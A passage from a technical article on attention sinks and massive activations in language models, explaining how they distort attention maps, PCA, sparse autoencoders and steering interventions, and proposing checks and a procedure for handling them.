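This mistake is especially tempting when the sink is a digit. Of the 87 secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B, about 15 were the digits "0", "1" or "8" and two were equals signs (calculated from the published shares). In a mathematical solution, a reader expects to find important intermediate results at these tokens.

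Averaging attention over layers can hide the fact that a token is a sink in only a few of them. If a token receives an average weight of 0.3 in the two layers where it is a sink and 0.001 in the other 46, its average over all 48 layers is about 0.013, or 13 times that of a token that always receives 0.001. The averaged map would make the token look important throughout the network.

A token that becomes a sink may have carried useful content in earlier layers. For example, a digit could become a sink in layer 22 but still have an ordinary hidden state in layer 15, where an attention head could move information from it to a later token. High attention to the digit before layer 22 is therefore better evidence that its content matters than high attention afterwards.

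Another possibility is that a secondary sink has a function of its own. A line break between two steps could mark the tokens after it as part of the new step. The sink would then matter to the model's reasoning as a marker of structure, not as a source of the numbers beside it. A "1" in the middle of a calculation is less obviously a boundary. Wong and colleagues found that secondary sinks have shorter value vectors than average, which fits the do-nothing explanation better. They do not report how much each sink contributes in each head, and they leave open how it affects the generated text.

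### Checking a bright column

Three checks, in order of increasing effort, help to decide what attention to a token in the middle of a text means.

The easiest check is to look at the token's attention column and hidden state layer by layer. A secondary sink is less likely if attention to the token rises without the sudden jump in the hidden state's length that creates such a sink, or if the attention comes from only one or two heads and a few related tokens. Comparing the token with other line breaks or other copies of the same digit also helps. If all of them attract similar attention in the same head, the head may just be responding to that kind of token.

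Next, one can calculate the length of the sink's contribution, a_ij × (W_O v_j), and compare it with those of the other tokens. If it is short, the head takes little from the sink, however bright the sink's column is in the attention map. This has to be done head by head, because a layer average could hide one head in which the sink's value vector is long. If the contribution is long, the head is doing something, but it could be adding a constant term, a tag or real content.

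Ablation, or removing something to observe the effect, can separate these possibilities. A researcher would set the token's contribution to zero from its creation layer onwards, keep all attention weights fixed, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. Doing the same to ordinary tokens with contributions of similar length would provide a control. If the answer becomes clearly less likely only when the suspected sink is removed, the token does something in those layers. Exchanging its value with that of another secondary sink would then help show whether its particular content matters. If removal makes the correct answer clearly less likely but the exchange does not, the model probably uses the token as a constant or a marker and not for the digit or the step.

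If removal has no effect, the later layers don't depend on the token, but the model may still have used its content before it became a sink. Repeating the ablation in the earlier layers would test that. Removing the contributions of all secondary sinks in the text together would also be useful, since one may make up for the loss of another.

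## How do sinks affect the analysis of hidden states and interventions?

Researchers also study hidden states directly, by averaging them, looking for their main directions or training a second network to break them into parts. Sinks can distort all of these analyses because their hidden states have such large norms, even when the sinks contribute little to any head's output.

### One long vector among a thousand

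Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. One is a sink whose hidden state has a norm of 1,000, and the hidden states of the other 999 each have a norm of 10. The sink's squared norm is 1,000,000 and the others' squared norms add up to 99,900, so the sink accounts for about 91% of the total.

This is hard to see from the average norm, which the sink raises only from 10 to 11. The average vector changes much more. If the ordinary hidden states point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out and contribute a vector of length 0.3 to the average, while the sink contributes one of length 1. The average then points mainly in the sink's direction. This matters for experiments that replace a token's state with an average. Wong and colleagues avoided the problem in their swapping experiment by leaving sinks out of the average.

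Principal component analysis has the same weakness because it ranks directions by squared length. In the example, the first component has about 91% of the variance, and subtracting the average vector first makes almost no difference. Reconstruction losses usually add up squared errors, so a method that reproduced the sink exactly and returned zero for every other token would still account for 91% of the total squared length. A 1% error in the sink's length would add as much to the loss as returning zero for an ordinary token (all calculated).

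### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this result. They put a text's hidden states into a matrix with one row per token. The squared singular values of this matrix, σ_1², σ_2² and so on, divide the total squared norm among directions at right angles to one another. If p_j is the share of direction j, the entropy

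H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

is low when a few directions hold nearly everything. Let M be the squared norm of the first token, R the total squared norm of the others, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

σ_1² ≥ M + αR, and so p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

The bound holds because σ_1² is the largest total squared length that the rows can have along any one direction, and along the first token's direction that total is M + αR. With α = 0, the bound gives the 91% in the example. It also limits the entropy to at most 1.3 bits, whereas 999 equally long vectors at right angles to each other would have an entropy of almost 10 bits (calculated).

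Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this compression in Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B, using 7,500 school-level math problems. They also found it in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but used only one problem for those. The compression typically lasts from about 20% to 85% of a model's depth. It ends mainly because the other tokens' hidden states grow longer, not because the first token's shrinks. In Gemma 7B, the first token's hidden state is long from the start, and the same imbalance develops as the other tokens' hidden states get shorter.

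Changes in the first token's norm from one layer to the next had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy but only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate, so the norm is a better guide to compression than to attention sinks.

To test the cause, the researchers set to zero what the MLP adds to the first token at the layers where massive activations arise. In LLaMA3 8B, doing this at one layer kept their entropy measure between 0.4 and 0.5, instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and reduced the sink rate from 85% or more to zero. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, they had to do it at several layers to eliminate the compression. They also mention models in which sinks persisted after the compression had gone, as also happened when Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation.

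The effect on entropy comes partly from how entropy is measured. Deleting the first token's row from the matrix could raise the entropy just as much without changing the model. Low entropy over all tokens may be due to one token, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has compressed the rest of the text.

The effect on sinks is more informative, but this kind of edit can also break the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar edit in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the part of an early MLP's output that lies along the first principal component of the middle-layer hidden states. Perplexity rose from about 13 to about 55,000 (calculated from the published losses), while removing a random direction left it at 13. Restoring the component in the middle of the network barely helped, so its absence had already disrupted the layers in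 between.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest that compression explains why simple classifiers work best on hidden states from the middle layers. Delisle and Tan's results make this doubtful. In eight models, removing the dominant direction (the first principal component) changed the average accuracy of such classifiers by less than 0.2 percentage points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a classifier that used only this direction reached 39% accuracy, compared with 86% for the full hidden state. The dominant direction thus contains little of the information the classifiers need.

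### Masking the first token is not always enough

If only the first token has a long vector, leaving that token out solves the problem. Delisle and Tan tested this on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The table shows the share of variance along the first principal component in a middle layer, recalculated after each exclusion.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
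|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the dominance comes from position 0, but in Pythia and Qwen, later tokens are enough to sustain it. The result also depends on the input format. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without its start marker, the share after removing the first position was 91% instead of 3%.

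A few later tokens can have this effect. If the example text had a second sink with the same norm and direction, the two would together account for 95% of the squared norm. Removing only the first token would lower the dominant direction's share to 91% (calculated).

In another test, Delisle and Tan replaced each hidden state's component along the dominant direction with its average at the same token position. Perplexity stayed at 13 in Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 13 to 85 in Qwen-2.5-7B (calculated). In Llama, a token's position is apparently enough to predict this component. In Qwen, the component at a given position varies between texts, and the model depends on that variation.

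Delisle and Tan do not say whether the later tokens in Qwen are secondary sinks or primary sinks, like the full stops and line breaks that have massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Secondary sinks make masking harder because a token can be ordinary in one layer and a sink in the next. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a mask made for layer 25 would wrongly exclude ordinary digits and line breaks at layer 15, and one made for layer 15 would miss all the secondary sinks at layer 25.

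### Sparse autoencoders

Long vectors cause particular trouble for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that try to break a hidden state into meaningful parts. An SAE learns a large set of directions, called features, and reconstructs each hidden state from a few of them:

reconstruction = constant + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

Here d_j is the direction of feature j and z_j is its strength, which is zero for most features. A common version, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features for each token. Researchers hope a feature will represent something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

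Because training minimises the squared error, an SAE can score well by reconstructing the sinks. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. If that component has a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

error share outside the component ≈ total error share / (1 − w)

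Sinks also affect which features look important. Suppose a sink's hidden state is (1000, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) could reconstruct it, and so could two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 833, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing either of these two would leave a second coordinate of 667 or −667 instead of 0, which could disrupt the model badly and make the removed feature look essential.

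The choice between such combinations is arbitrary, so it differs between training runs. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. In GPT-2, penalising the strengths of features as well as limiting their number raised the share of top features with a counterpart from 6% to 95%.

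Published SAEs handle hidden states with very large norms in different ways. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team filtered out hidden states with extremely large norms but did not give the cutoff. The paper reports that these outliers are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token, and does not mention outliers in the middle of a text.

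According to Delisle and Tan, the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs exclude start, end and padding tokens. That rule depends on a token's type, so it would miss a sink on a comma or a digit. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes dividing all hidden states by one fixed number to make their average squared norm equal to 1, which leaves a sink's vector just as long relative to those of other tokens. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 instead rescale each token's vector separately, which removes the difference in length.

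*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes SAEs for layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on the assistant's turns in conversations. This excludes the start of the conversation, but it doesn't by itself exclude sinks inside an answer. Secondary sinks in this model start at layers 11 and 12, so some could still be active at layer 19. Some of these SAEs use the average hidden state of a whole turn, which a single vector with a large norm can dominate.

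Since *Qwen-Scope* gives no cutoff, Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm in Qwen3-8B-Base. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens, and the first component's share fell from over 99% to under 3%. The exact cutoff hardly matters in these layers because sinks have much larger norms than other tokens. But a cutoff that works there can fail near the end of the network. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens and left the share at 75%, while cutoffs of 5 and 10 times the median reduced it to 8%.

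The test passages were 128 tokens long, so 0.8% is about one token per passage, and most of the removed tokens were probably first tokens. The share rose from 0.80% at layer 7 to 0.82% at layer 18, or about 20 extra tokens in 100,000 (calculated). This increase fits the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found starting at layer 16 in Qwen3-8B, but Delisle and Tan do not identify the extra tokens.

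Filtering during training also causes a problem when someone later applies the SAE to a whole text. With all tokens included, one *Qwen-Scope* SAE for layer 7 had a slightly larger error than always predicting the average hidden state. Without the longest vectors, its error was 24% of that baseline's. There is therefore reason to distrust the features such an SAE assigns to secondary sinks in long reasoning.

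Delisle and Tan propose removing the first principal component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features with a counterpart in another run to between 73% and 99.5%. The method may also work for secondary sinks, because they point in nearly the same direction as the first token and their positions don't have to be listed. But a token that barely meets the 0.95 cosine threshold would keep 31% of its norm after the shared direction is removed (calculated). If its norm were originally 1,000, the remaining norm would still be about 31 times that of an ordinary token in the example.

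### Does a sink keep its earlier content?

When a token becomes a secondary sink, its hidden state takes a new direction but can still contain the content it gathered in earlier layers. The MLP adds its output to the hidden state, so that content remains unless the output cancels it.

However, the next layer receives that content in a much weaker form. If a state of length 10 gains a sink vector of length 1,000 at right angles to it, the old content has about 1% of the total length after normalisation. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the normalised vectors of tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another.

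To test directly whether the old content survives, researchers could remove the sink direction from the hidden states of secondary sinks and train a probe on the rest to predict the digit or the solution step in which the digit appears. They could compare the probe's accuracy just before the creation layer, just after it and after the sink has ended. To find out whether the model uses any content the probe detects, they could swap the remaining components of two sinks and check whether the answer changes.

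### Interventions that do not transfer

The norm of a token's hidden state also affects how strongly an intervention acts on it. Steering, for example, adds a chosen vector to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. A vector of length 5 at right angles to a hidden state of norm 10 turns it by 27 degrees, but turns a hidden state of norm 1,000 by only 0.3 degrees. After normalisation, the same edit may therefore have a large effect on ordinary tokens and almost none on sinks.

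Some interventions target the sinks themselves. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most before they reach the attention block. This weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose from 86.7% to 87.5%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model can tolerate somewhat weaker sinks, whereas removing them completely wrecked Llama-3.1-8B.

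In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Fan Yang and Yue Song edited the spectrum of the hidden states to see how sinks in later layers would respond. They subtracted the average hidden state and calculated the singular values of what remained. They then changed up to 32 of the largest:

log σ'_j = log σ_j + η d_j

The vector d is a learned direction, and η sets the strength of the edit. They rescaled the new values to keep the total squared norm the same, and left the average and the singular directions unchanged. They edited the hidden states after a layer had computed its attention, so the edit could affect only later layers. The table shows the strength of later sinks after an edit along d, minus their strength after an edit of the same size in the opposite direction. An edit's size is its norm divided by the norm of all hidden states together.

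| Model | Edit of 2.5% | Edit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −0.005 | −0.008 |
| GLM-Z1 | −0.015 | −0.030 |
| GPT-OSS | +0.056 | – |

Moving along the learned direction weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them on all 30 test prompts in GPT-OSS. But in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the direction came from the difference between prompts close to forming a sink and prompts further from it, while in GPT-OSS it came from the difference between prompts with strong and weak later sinks. The opposite results therefore don't show that the same edit has opposite effects in different models.

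Comparisons with random directions are another reason for caution. In GPT-OSS, the learned direction's effect was only just outside the range of −0.055 to +0.055 that covered the middle 95% of 64 random edits of the same size. In Qwen2.5, the 2.5% edit was not clearly distinguishable from random edits (p = 0.06), but the 5% edit was (p = 0.03).

Results did not transfer reliably even within one model. In GLM-Z1, the edit slightly strengthened later sinks when the prompt was within four layers of forming one, and clearly weakened them when it was at least eight layers away. In GPT-OSS, the edit had a large effect at layer 10, a small one at layer 9 and almost none at layer 8. By layer 10, the change made at layer 8 had a relative size of 3.5%, larger than the 2.5% of a direct edit there. But the layers in between had changed its direction, and its cosine with the direct edit was only 0.65.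 An intervention therefore needs to be tested separately for each model and layer, and its size alone does not predict its effect.

### A procedure for working with hidden states

1. **Detect sinks separately at each layer.** Plot the tokens' norms and look for a gap before choosing a cutoff, because the right multiple of the median changes with depth. Then calculate each long token's cosine with the first token and use attention weights to confirm that it is a sink.
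2. **Report results with and without sinks.** Repeat the analysis with all tokens, without the first token and without any detected sinks, and say how many tokens each exclusion removes. If the result changes only when the later sinks are gone, masking position 0 would have been misleading.
3. **Give the size of an edit relative to each token's own norm.** In the example text, 2.5% of the norm of all hidden states together is a vector of length 26, more than twice as long as an ordinary token's entire hidden state (calculated).
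4. **Match controls by token type and norm.** For a sink on a line break, an ordinary line break matches the type but not the norm, while another sink matches the norm but perhaps not the type. Using both kinds of control helps to separate the effect of a token's content from the effect of its length.
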